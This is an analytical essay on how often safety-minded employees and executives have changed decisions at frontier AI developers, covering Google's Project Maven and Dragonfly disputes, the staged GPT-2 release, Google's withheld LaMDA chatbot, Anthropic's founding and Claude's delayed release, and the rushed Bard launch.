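# How often safety-minded insiders have changed decisions at frontier AI developers, 2018 to 2026

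## What insiders can do, and how to tell whether it worked

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of their employees, executives and board members try to make them reduce the harm their AI could do. How much these safety-minded insiders achieve is hard to judge, as two episodes at Google show. In 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, and the count later reached roughly a thousand, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*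 that Google's leadership did not back down. Either Google's staff lost much of their ability to change what the company would otherwise have decided, or they had less of it in 2018 than it seemed.

The answer matters well beyond military contracts, because some plans for handling dangerous AI rely on concerned people already working at the companies. These plans are meant for a fast takeoff, in which AI capability rises so quickly that outside institutions have little time to respond. Regulators and journalists might then learn what a company had built only after it had made the important decisions.

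In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated how far ahead of outsiders insiders are. His median guess was that a job at a frontier developer would tell him about as much as learning today what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. He expects competition to shrink this small lead further in the near term. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the first and largest stage of its training) about seven months before releasing it, and competition would now keep most companies from waiting that long. But a company whose AI had begun to speed up its own research might feel far enough ahead to stop releasing its best models. Much more progress would then happen in two months, and public input might come too late to reverse anything.

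*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react to what is coming. An insider who wins a release delay may widen that gap. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario of extreme secrecy, in which a company could replace most of its junior researchers with AI systems, keep a few senior people to direct them, and use AI to watch its internal computers for leaks. If an employee did post a warning, readers might well take it for more hype. The essay rates this outcome as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

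Whether people worried about AI safety should take jobs at these companies is a separate dispute, but both sides need to know what insiders have achieved so far.

### Four sources of leverage

Two standard terms, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But the people who care most are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics. In his scheme, loyalty keeps them arguing for longer.

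Some insiders at AI developers also have the authority to make decisions themselves, so they don't need to persuade anyone, and many know things that the public does not.

**Formal authority** is a right to decide or block something under a company's rules, such as a board vote or sign-off on a release. It makes a person what political scientists call a "veto player", someone whose agreement a change requires. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find critical security flaws in operating systems and browsers, to about forty organisations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that no regulator forced it to. The people entitled to release the model more widely chose not to, and outsiders cannot tell whether a worried colleague changed their minds or they had never planned a wider release.

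**Voice** covers memos, petitions, meetings and any other attempt to change a decision by speaking up from inside. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the 2026 Pentagon deal. He made his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and drafted a framework of limits for government contracts. Google signed the deal, and Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that nobody evaluated his framework.

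**Exit** means resigning over a decision, or threatening to. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats a threat to quit as a direct negotiation, in which the company concedes changes up to some limit on the total burden. The employee can pick the changes that improve safety most within that limit and, while still working there, check that the company makes them. Much of this advantage disappears if management only wants to calm a discontented workforce, because it will then choose whatever appeases people with the least burden to the company. Someone who has already resigned can no longer pick the changes or check that they are made. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts.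 Her resignation harmed Google, though losing one engineer does little harm to a company of that size.

**Disclosure** is taking internal information to the press, the public, a regulator or a court. Liguori did this too, and Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. That change did not affect the contracts she had resigned over.

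### Why AI workers had bargaining power

A petition or resignation carries little weight if the company can easily do without the people behind it. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield asked why AI workers had won as much as they had. He borrowed a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, in which a side is strong if it can make a breakdown in talks damaging to its opponent while keeping its own losses bearable.

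By that measure AI workers were in a strong position, because their skills were scarce. Estimates of the world's supply of AI talent ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Their employers ran services that needed constant upkeep, so a company could not wait out a dispute with only a few staff. Google also sold to the public, so it had to protect its reputation more than a contractor like Palantir, which had a few large clients. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had advised researchers to "vote with their feet".

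The workers' scarcity counted for more because they could act together. Belfield found that they had a shared identity, built on the same few conferences, open publication and strong norms of responsibility. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. But few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements restricted what they could say in public, even after leaving.

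Belfield also argued that staff could be veto players without any formal right to block decisions. Managers and the US government had treated military AI as a matter between the two of them, and were unprepared when they found that they also needed employees' cooperation. Employees keep this kind of veto only while their cooperation is needed.

Belfield's analysis rests on a handful of campaigns, and several of the clearest wins came in 2018, so it is better read as a plausible explanation of those wins than as a tested theory. He left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand, and whether a larger and more varied workforce would stay united. The later evidence is mostly discouraging for insiders. Reis observed in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened. Current and former Google employees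 gave Nolan several reasons for this in 2026: layoffs had weakened staff, companies hoped that AI might replace engineers, and after Maven Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. These are the impressions of a few people, several of them unhappy with Google, but they fit Belfield's account because they describe the erosion of conditions that he thought gave workers power.

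Insiders may have less leverage during a fast takeoff, because a company whose AI systems can do most of the research may need its staff less than it ever has. This could happen even if the staff know more than ever about what outsiders are missing.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Five questions help to tell whether staff who reportedly forced a company to back down had real leverage or only appeared to.

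1. **What did the insiders ask for?** A company can answer a demand to cancel a project with a new ethics policy, and both sides may then call the result a win.
2. **Did the decision change?** The comparison is between what the company had planned and what it went on to do. An announcement is not enough.
3. **Did the insiders cause the change?** This depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if they had not acted. Cost, legal advice, technical trouble or a lost customer can each produce a retreat that looks like a response to protest.
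4. **Did the change last?** A company can restore a cancelled plan a year later, under another name or after its critics have left.
5. **Did the work move elsewhere?** Substitution occurs when another team or company does the work that the insiders refused.

A clear victory can still fail on the last two. Suppose a developer called Alder agrees in March to build a system that ranks asylum applications for a government ministry, with delivery due in September. Five hundred employees ask it to cancel, and two engineers who would be hard to replace threaten to resign. Alder cancels in May, and its chief executive admits that the company would have gone ahead if staff hadn't objected. The insiders asked for something definite and got it, and they clearly caused the cancellation.

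In June the ministry hires a rival of Alder's, which delivers in November. The next spring Alder signs a general contract that lets the ministry use its models for any lawful purpose, including ranking asylum applications. The ministry has received its system two months late and now has two suppliers. If the rival's system makes more mistakes than Alder's would have, some applicants are worse off than if nobody had protested.

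Two months may still matter, for instance if a court is about to rule on such systems. The protest might also make other developers wary of similar work. But these are much smaller claims than the one the May headlines would have supported, and each needs its own evidence. Substitution is also easier when many companies are willing to sell. When Google signed its 2026 deal, it said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies supplying AI for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Staff at any one of those companies could stop it from contributing, but the Pentagon could still buy AI from the others.

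### What becomes public, and who tells it

The publicly known cases are not a representative sample of what insiders have tried. They come disproportionately from disputes that went badly enough for someone to sign a letter, resign or call a reporter. If a researcher raises a problem in a planning meeting and the team drops the plan that afternoon, nobody has a reason to publicise it. The public also doesn't hear about a researcher whose manager listens politely and carries on, if the researcher then keeps quiet and stays. Because both successes and failures are missing, a count of the known cases cannot give a success rate, and it is not clear whether the count would overstate or understate it.

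Contracts and fear make the record even less complete. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation, according to a Chinese account of the interview, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation. Insiders also see only part of what happens. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them about it.

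Companies have reason to present caution as their own idea. A reputation for care helps with customers, recruits and governments, and a company that held back a model for lack of computing power would lose little by citing safety. Companies can also change their account later. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had held back GPT-2, an early language model, over concerns about malicious use, and then argued that those concerns had proved overblown. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its own history.

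People who leave also have something to defend. They may want to justify what they gave up by resigning, or explain why they stayed as long as they did. Turner's essay is a detailed first-hand account of a failed attempt, but he thinks powerful colleagues broke their promises, so it is good evidence of what he did and weaker evidence of his colleagues' motives. Numbers need the same care. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) traces the widely repeated figure that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left by August 2024 to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself quit the company.

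Readers' existing views also affect how they interpret what insiders say. When OpenAI employees published an open letter about AI risk in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people already worried about AI would see insiders confirming the danger, while sceptics would see another warning without evidence. Documents written before anyone knew how a dispute would end, and admissions that embarrass the person making them, are less open to this problem. Neither kind of evidence is public for most of the decisions in question.

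## Google staff and Project Maven, 2018 to 2021

In April 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, approved a plan to use AI on video from military drones, which recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. The programme, Project Maven, would use software to find and mark vehicles, people and other objects for analysts to check. Early versions worked badly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia, among the first users, found the software useless and disconnected it.

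Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, thought only technology companies could help him build what he wanted. Google joined in September 2017. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted messages in which Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, described a five-month race for the work among "AI heavyweights". Amazon was one of the competitors. Google's share was worth $15 million over 18 months, but Black expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. She also valued the Pentagon's help speeding up a security certification that Google's cloud business needed for larger government contracts.

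Google kept its part in Project Maven quiet. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that let Google block any press release. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, favoured publicising ordinary cloud services without mentioning AI, according to emails quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After employee backlash, Google nixes renewal of Project Maven military AI project* (2018). She worried that the media would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. Black predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested that Google announce it first, but Google never did.

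### From a mailing list to 4,000 signatures

Most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing of the Maven contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. About a week later, Conger and Cameron made the story public in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified images, that people would review whatever the software flagged, and that the uses were "non-offensive".

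Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), citing people familiar with the dispute, reported that Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, agreed to postpone the feature, though one source remembered only a reduction in its scope. The feature was not very hard to build, so Google could have given the job to others. But the "Group of Nine" became heroes to like-minded colleagues, and current and former employees credited them with setting off the larger protest.

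That protest centred on a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The signers demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). By 4 April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that dozens of senior engineers had signed. The total was close to 4,000 by mid-May and had passed 4,000 by June, only about 5% of Google's full-time staff.

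In April, Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them (Fortune, 2018). She apologised for signing the contract without such rules but did not offer to end it.

In May about a dozen employees resigned, which Gizmodo described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Several complained as much about secrecy and executives who had stopped listening as about drones. Academics backed the employees in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, a letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. They asked Google to end the contract, to keep its technology and its users' personal data out of military operations, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Nearly 300 had signed by 15 May and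 1,179 by 25 June.

On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Pichai published the company's AI principles six days later.

### Why Google gave way

Google was still defending Maven in mid-May, despite nearly 4,000 signatures and the resignations. It backed down in the same week that newspapers published the sales team's emails. The emails were especially awkward for Greene, who had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. In a note on 8 June, which Bloomberg saw, she admitted that the figure was wrong and said she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and caused more bad press. The timing suggests that publicity achieved something that signatures alone had not, but Google had been working on its principles for months and might already have decided to leave Maven.

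Managers also had reason to worry about recruitment. Employees had warned in their letter that Maven would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, and one who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend the company to anyone. This fits Belfield's argument that AI workers drew their bargaining power from scarcity. A dozen departures made little difference to a company with roughly 80,000 employees, so the threat lay in what other staff and future recruits might do. There is less evidence that this threat decided the matter, and no executive is on record as naming it as the reason.

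Giving up Maven also cost Google little. The contract brought in about $10 million a year, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017. Google's executives cared more about the contracts that might follow, above all JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. But *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* (Bergen, 2018) reported that Google had been unlikely to win JEDI even before the protests, because rivals had more experience with the systems that large agencies use.

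The public also saw Maven as Google's project, so Google took most of the criticism. Amazon had competed for the work, and one of the leaked emails mentioned that Amazon's cloud division already handled some Maven workloads, but the Pentagon refused to name its contractors. Google therefore could not easily argue that refusing was pointless because everyone else had agreed. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms when Google signed its deal for classified work, as Nolan noted.

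### What Google kept

The contract ran until it expired in March 2019. According to an internal timeline, Air Force analysts were due to start testing Google's product in June 2018, the same month Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan for the remaining nine months.

Google then helped with the handover. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. That company would run part of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. The internal ethics review that Google had set up after the protest had approved the arrangement.

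The AI principles fell short of the staff's second demand in a similar way. Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" and any technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the same document, it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

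What Google's principles excluded depended on who interpreted them. Google had always described Maven as a non-offensive tool that flagged images for people to review. A second Maven, described the same way, might have been allowed under the rule on weapons. The rule on surveillance referred to norms that Google did not define. Pichai also did not explain how anyone would hold the company to its principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out.

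The organisers had expected some of this. On the day of Greene's announcement, one of them emailed the letter's signers to celebrate and to report her promise that Google would not pursue "similar" Pentagon contracts. The email, which Bergen quoted, also urged them not to let Google exclude them from deciding how the principles would work. The published principles gave employees no right to block a contract and left management to decide what counted as similar. Staff also disagreed about which military work was acceptable. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, was willing to sell services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons, while other employees opposed any further work for the Pentagon.

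### Who took over Maven

Kraus writes that the Pentagon's Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after March 2019, with another company maintaining them. Apple, which had shown less interest in military contracts than its competitors, bought that company in early 2020. Wingfield and Gold reported in *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition* that Apple then stopped the work. The acquisition therefore ended maintenance of the algorithms for Maven, which the protest had not done.

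Anduril, a defence company founded by Palmer Luckey, had already won a Maven contract in 2018, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Microsoft began related work in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, under contracts that Data Center Dynamics valued at about $30 million and $20 million respectively. Both figures come from records found by Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist. Together, the two contracts were worth more than three times what Google had expected from its first 18 months.

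Palantir, a data analysis company with long experience of military work, gained the most. Cukor had championed its software in Afghanistan in 2011, and in 2018 he brought the company in to help build a single platform for viewing Maven's results. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". But Palantir was working on a display platform while Google worked on image recognition, so Palantir's gain does not show that the protest handed Maven to a company whose staff would not object. Poulson also doubts, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, that Palantir and Anduril "took over" from Google, because public records do not show how much work Amazon and Microsoft went on doing.

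The platform became the Maven Smart System, which combines video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets and weapons. In 2022 an American unit used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267. By May 2025 the system had more than 20,000 users, and the limit on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in a memo that the system would become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

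The system used in Iran does far more than the image recognition that Google worked on, so nobody can know what Google would have built if it had stayed. The staff kept Google from helping to build the system for at least a few years, but the military got it anyway.

The Google staff who protested may have slowed Project Maven down. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback, and one member of the Maven team has blamed it for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. He argued that they would have lived if Maven's software had reached the drones' cameras sooner. He has a stake in the project, and his claim assumes both that the protest caused the delay and that the software would have prevented the mistake. Maven also spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest, which makes a long delay less plausible. Any delay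 could have either harmed or protected civilians, because better detection may prevent some mistaken strikes, while faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes.

### Dragonfly, dismissals and closed forums

Two months after Google published its principles, a leaked memo revealed that it was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Dragonfly would block sites that the Chinese government disliked and reportedly link searches to users' phone numbers. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more transparency and a say in such projects. Poulson resigned over Dragonfly. In November, hundreds of employees publicly called on Google to cancel the project, and colleagues gave more than $200,000 to a fund for anyone who might strike or quit.

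The decisive objection to Dragonfly may have come from a smaller group, Google's own privacy team. In December 2018 reporters learned that Google had effectively shut the project down after a confrontation with members of that team. An engineer on the project had already accused managers of keeping privacy and security staff out of it. A Google security director denied this, and the company said that privacy reviews were "non-negotiable". If they were, Dragonfly could not launch without passing one, which gave the privacy team some formal authority.

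Vice President Mike Pence also called for Google to end Dragonfly, and General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior military officer, said he found it inexplicable that Google would work in China while withdrawing from work with the Pentagon. Leaving Maven had made Dragonfly harder to defend in Washington. In March 2019, employees found about 100 people still assigned to Dragonfly, and in July a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it.

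Google also became less tolerant of protest. In November 2018 about 20,000 employees walked out over its handling of sexual misconduct by executives. In April 2019 two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, wrote that managers had demoted or reassigned them in retaliation, which Google denied. Both had left by the end of July. In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, for looking at and sharing internal documents outside the scope of their jobs. Their supporters replied that reading widely was normal at Google and that the rule was new and vague. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, issued a complaint accusing Google of interfering with legally protected organising.

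Over the same period Google made it harder for staff to find each other. In 2019 it issued guidelines on political speech at work, held fewer company-wide meetings and limited them to products and strategy. It also introduced a calendar tool that tracked events with more than 100 participants, which activists saw as surveillance. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google closed its internal mailing lists and social network because of what it had learned from that dispute. The Maven protest had started on a mailing list, though Google may have had other reasons, including leaks and bitter political arguments among staff.

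The best-known dismissals involved Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had hired to study the harms of AI and who led its Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. Google refused and immediately ended her employment, which it called a resignation and Gebru calls a firing. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research.

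More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Pichai apologised for the way her departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company, but Google did not take her back. Her offer to leave had given her no leverage because her managers were willing to lose her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had searched her own messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential documents out of the company. The paper appeared the next month despite Google's attempt to suppress it, but the company had lost both leaders of the team that might have raised similar concerns from inside.

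### The five questions applied

In the Maven letter, Google staff demanded that the company cancel the project immediately and permanently ban warfare technology. Anyone could check whether Google met these demands. It met neither in full, but let the contract expire and adopted a narrower policy.

Google's decision did change, although Greene played this down. She told staff, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," according to Fortune (2018), implying that Google was only letting it finish on schedule. But the emails show that the sales team expected the work to grow, and Google's engineers were already considering harder tasks that the military wanted. Without the protest, Google would probably have sought a follow-on contract.

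The evidence that insiders helped persuade Google not to renew its Maven contract is unusually good. Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to three people at the meeting cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). There is no sign that the Pentagon wanted to drop Google or that the technology had failed. Reporters and academics added to the pressure, but most of what the reporters knew came from people inside Google. The insiders' influence on Dragonfly is less clear, because politicians and the privacy team wanted the same outcome as the petitioners.

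The change lasted a few years. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, citing its AI principles and certifications that it lacked. By December 2022 it was sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). Poulson later found that Google had also won a small contract to sell the Pentagon AI for processing aerial images, which is close to what staff had objected to in 2018. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and signed the classified deal in 2026. Its withdrawal from Dragonfly has lasted longer, though the executive who announced it left open a return to Chinese search after consultation.

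Almost all of the Maven work moved elsewhere, some of it before Google had left. Stopping Dragonfly, Google's planned censored search engine for China, did not give Chinese users an uncensored one, since they already had censored ones such as Baidu. But the objectors mainly wanted to keep Google from helping with censorship, and they achieved that regardless of what other companies did. Many who signed the Maven letter could claim the same kind of success, though not those who had hoped to keep AI out of drone warfare.

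## Models held back before and after ChatGPT, 2019 to 2023

The Google staff who opposed Project Maven had to persuade managers who wanted the contract, but decisions about when to release a model are sometimes made by the people who have doubts. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each kept a working language model from the public, for between about seven months and nearly three years. Some of these delays had little to do with safety, and rivals were free to release their own models in the meantime.

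### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but chose not to release it. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released only a version about 8% of the full size and withheld the training data and code.

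The announcement had seven authors, including Dario Amodei, soon to be OpenAI's vice president of research; his sister Daniela Amodei; the policy specialists Jack Clark and Miles Brundage; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. They were senior enough not to need a petition. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They expected other researchers to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

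OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the gaps between releases gave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at four universities studied the model during that time. At Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on alone. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though until then the public had access only to the smaller versions.

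The delay did little to stop others from building such models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 the same month, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 had more effect on what others published. When OpenAI reported on its progress in August 2019, nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and two other teams, one at Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted staged releases. The delay therefore seems to have kept the public from downloading a model this capable for about six months. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so waiting had little downside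 beyond irritating other researchers.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

Researchers at Google wanted to release a chatbot they had built, but executives stopped them. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, started the project under the name Meena. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, joined later, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. After Google described Meena in a 2020 research paper, the team asked for at least a limited release like GPT-2's. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, recalled in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

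Google had written those principles during the Maven protest, and they now gave executives a reason to turn down a product. If Nemade is right, the protesters had some influence on a decision they had not anticipated.

Google also had other reasons to hesitate. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Fox Business, that executives feared for the company's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue. Nemade also cited reputation in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. Executives were not deferring to their own ethics researchers either. In late 2020, while executives were refusing to launch the chatbot, Google managers were trying to suppress Timnit Gebru's paper on the risks of similar models.

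De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google's voice assistant, Google Assistant. When they prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which put its own chatbots online the following year. They wanted Google to be less cautious, but their exit also failed as a bargaining move. Google let one of its best-known researchers become a competitor and still didn't launch LaMDA.

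Google kept training LaMDA with more data and computing power, tested it privately in Assistant and search, and says it improved the model's safety and accuracy. It opened a chatbot to the public in March 2023, nearly three years after the team first asked to release one. Competitors could build on Google's research, which was public all along. But Google may have been the only company able to launch a chatbot as good as LaMDA in 2020 or 2021, and its refusal could have postponed the wider race by a year or more. If so, this delay slowed the field most, and it is also the one in which safety concerns are hardest to separate from business concerns.

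### The exit that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020. Seven former OpenAI employees incorporated Anthropic the next month, according to *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next* (Thompson, 2023). Five of them had co-written the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. The departures included three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, so OpenAI lost much of the group that had publicly argued for holding that model back.

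Anthropic's founders have given a polite explanation for leaving OpenAI and a harsher one. On a March 2022 podcast, transcribed in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Dario Amodei described a "focused bet" on "scaling plus safety", meaning that they would build ever larger models and work on making them safe at the same time. Daniela Amodei said they wanted to keep together a group that could do this research. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) notes that in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, the siblings describe the tactics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Neither explanation includes a decision that OpenAI could have reversed to keep them. They seem to have given up on changing OpenAI, so their exit differs from a threat to quit unless the company backs down.

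Its effects have to be looked for at the new company instead. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the favourable case that safety researchers need a frontier model to study, because some dangers may appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. It also argues that a developer that puts safety first can adopt stricter rules and show that they are workable. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation test the models.

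On the unfavourable reading, people who had led the work on GPT-3 went on to do similar work at Anthropic, which needed investors and eventually customers. OpenAI carried on without them, so there were now two developers instead of one, each giving the other a reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledged the danger, writing that its safety work must not end up bringing dangerous technologies into use sooner.

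Anthropic trained a version of the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Thompson says training ended in August. Before the release, Anthropic published work on Constitutional AI, a training method that relies less on human feedback. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, after a delay of between seven months and a year, depending on which training date is used.

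Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race and that holding Claude back was "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). As chief executive, he has an interest in remembering the decision this way, but a statement Anthropic made in March 2023 partly supports him. The company said then that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

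Anthropic would hold back only until another company went first, which OpenAI did in November 2022, so the delay can have postponed the race by a few months at most. By March 2023 Anthropic was already selling a product as an additional competitor, while its contribution to higher standards still consisted mainly of research and plans.

### What ChatGPT did to the price of waiting

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. They therefore could not object to it. Some of those who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

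On 1 October, Altman had emailed OpenAI's board about a planned release, which he wanted to make "before Stability or someone else does". Stability is the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Willison quotes Altman's reasoning that releasing a model helps discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and makes it harder for new projects to raise money.

Google's caution did not last long after ChatGPT's release. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that Pichai and Jeff Dean told a staff meeting in December that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the risk to its reputation. In January, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, Google told employees to speed up work on a competitor. On 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on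 LaMDA. Microsoft was due to show its new Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, the next day.

Some Google employees begged the company to delay launching Bard, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized by Finimize. The investigation drew on internal messages and conversations with 18 current and former workers. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar", and another wrote that it was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Bard gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving. An internal safety team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready for general use. Google overruled the team and opened Bard to the public in March, describing it as an experiment.

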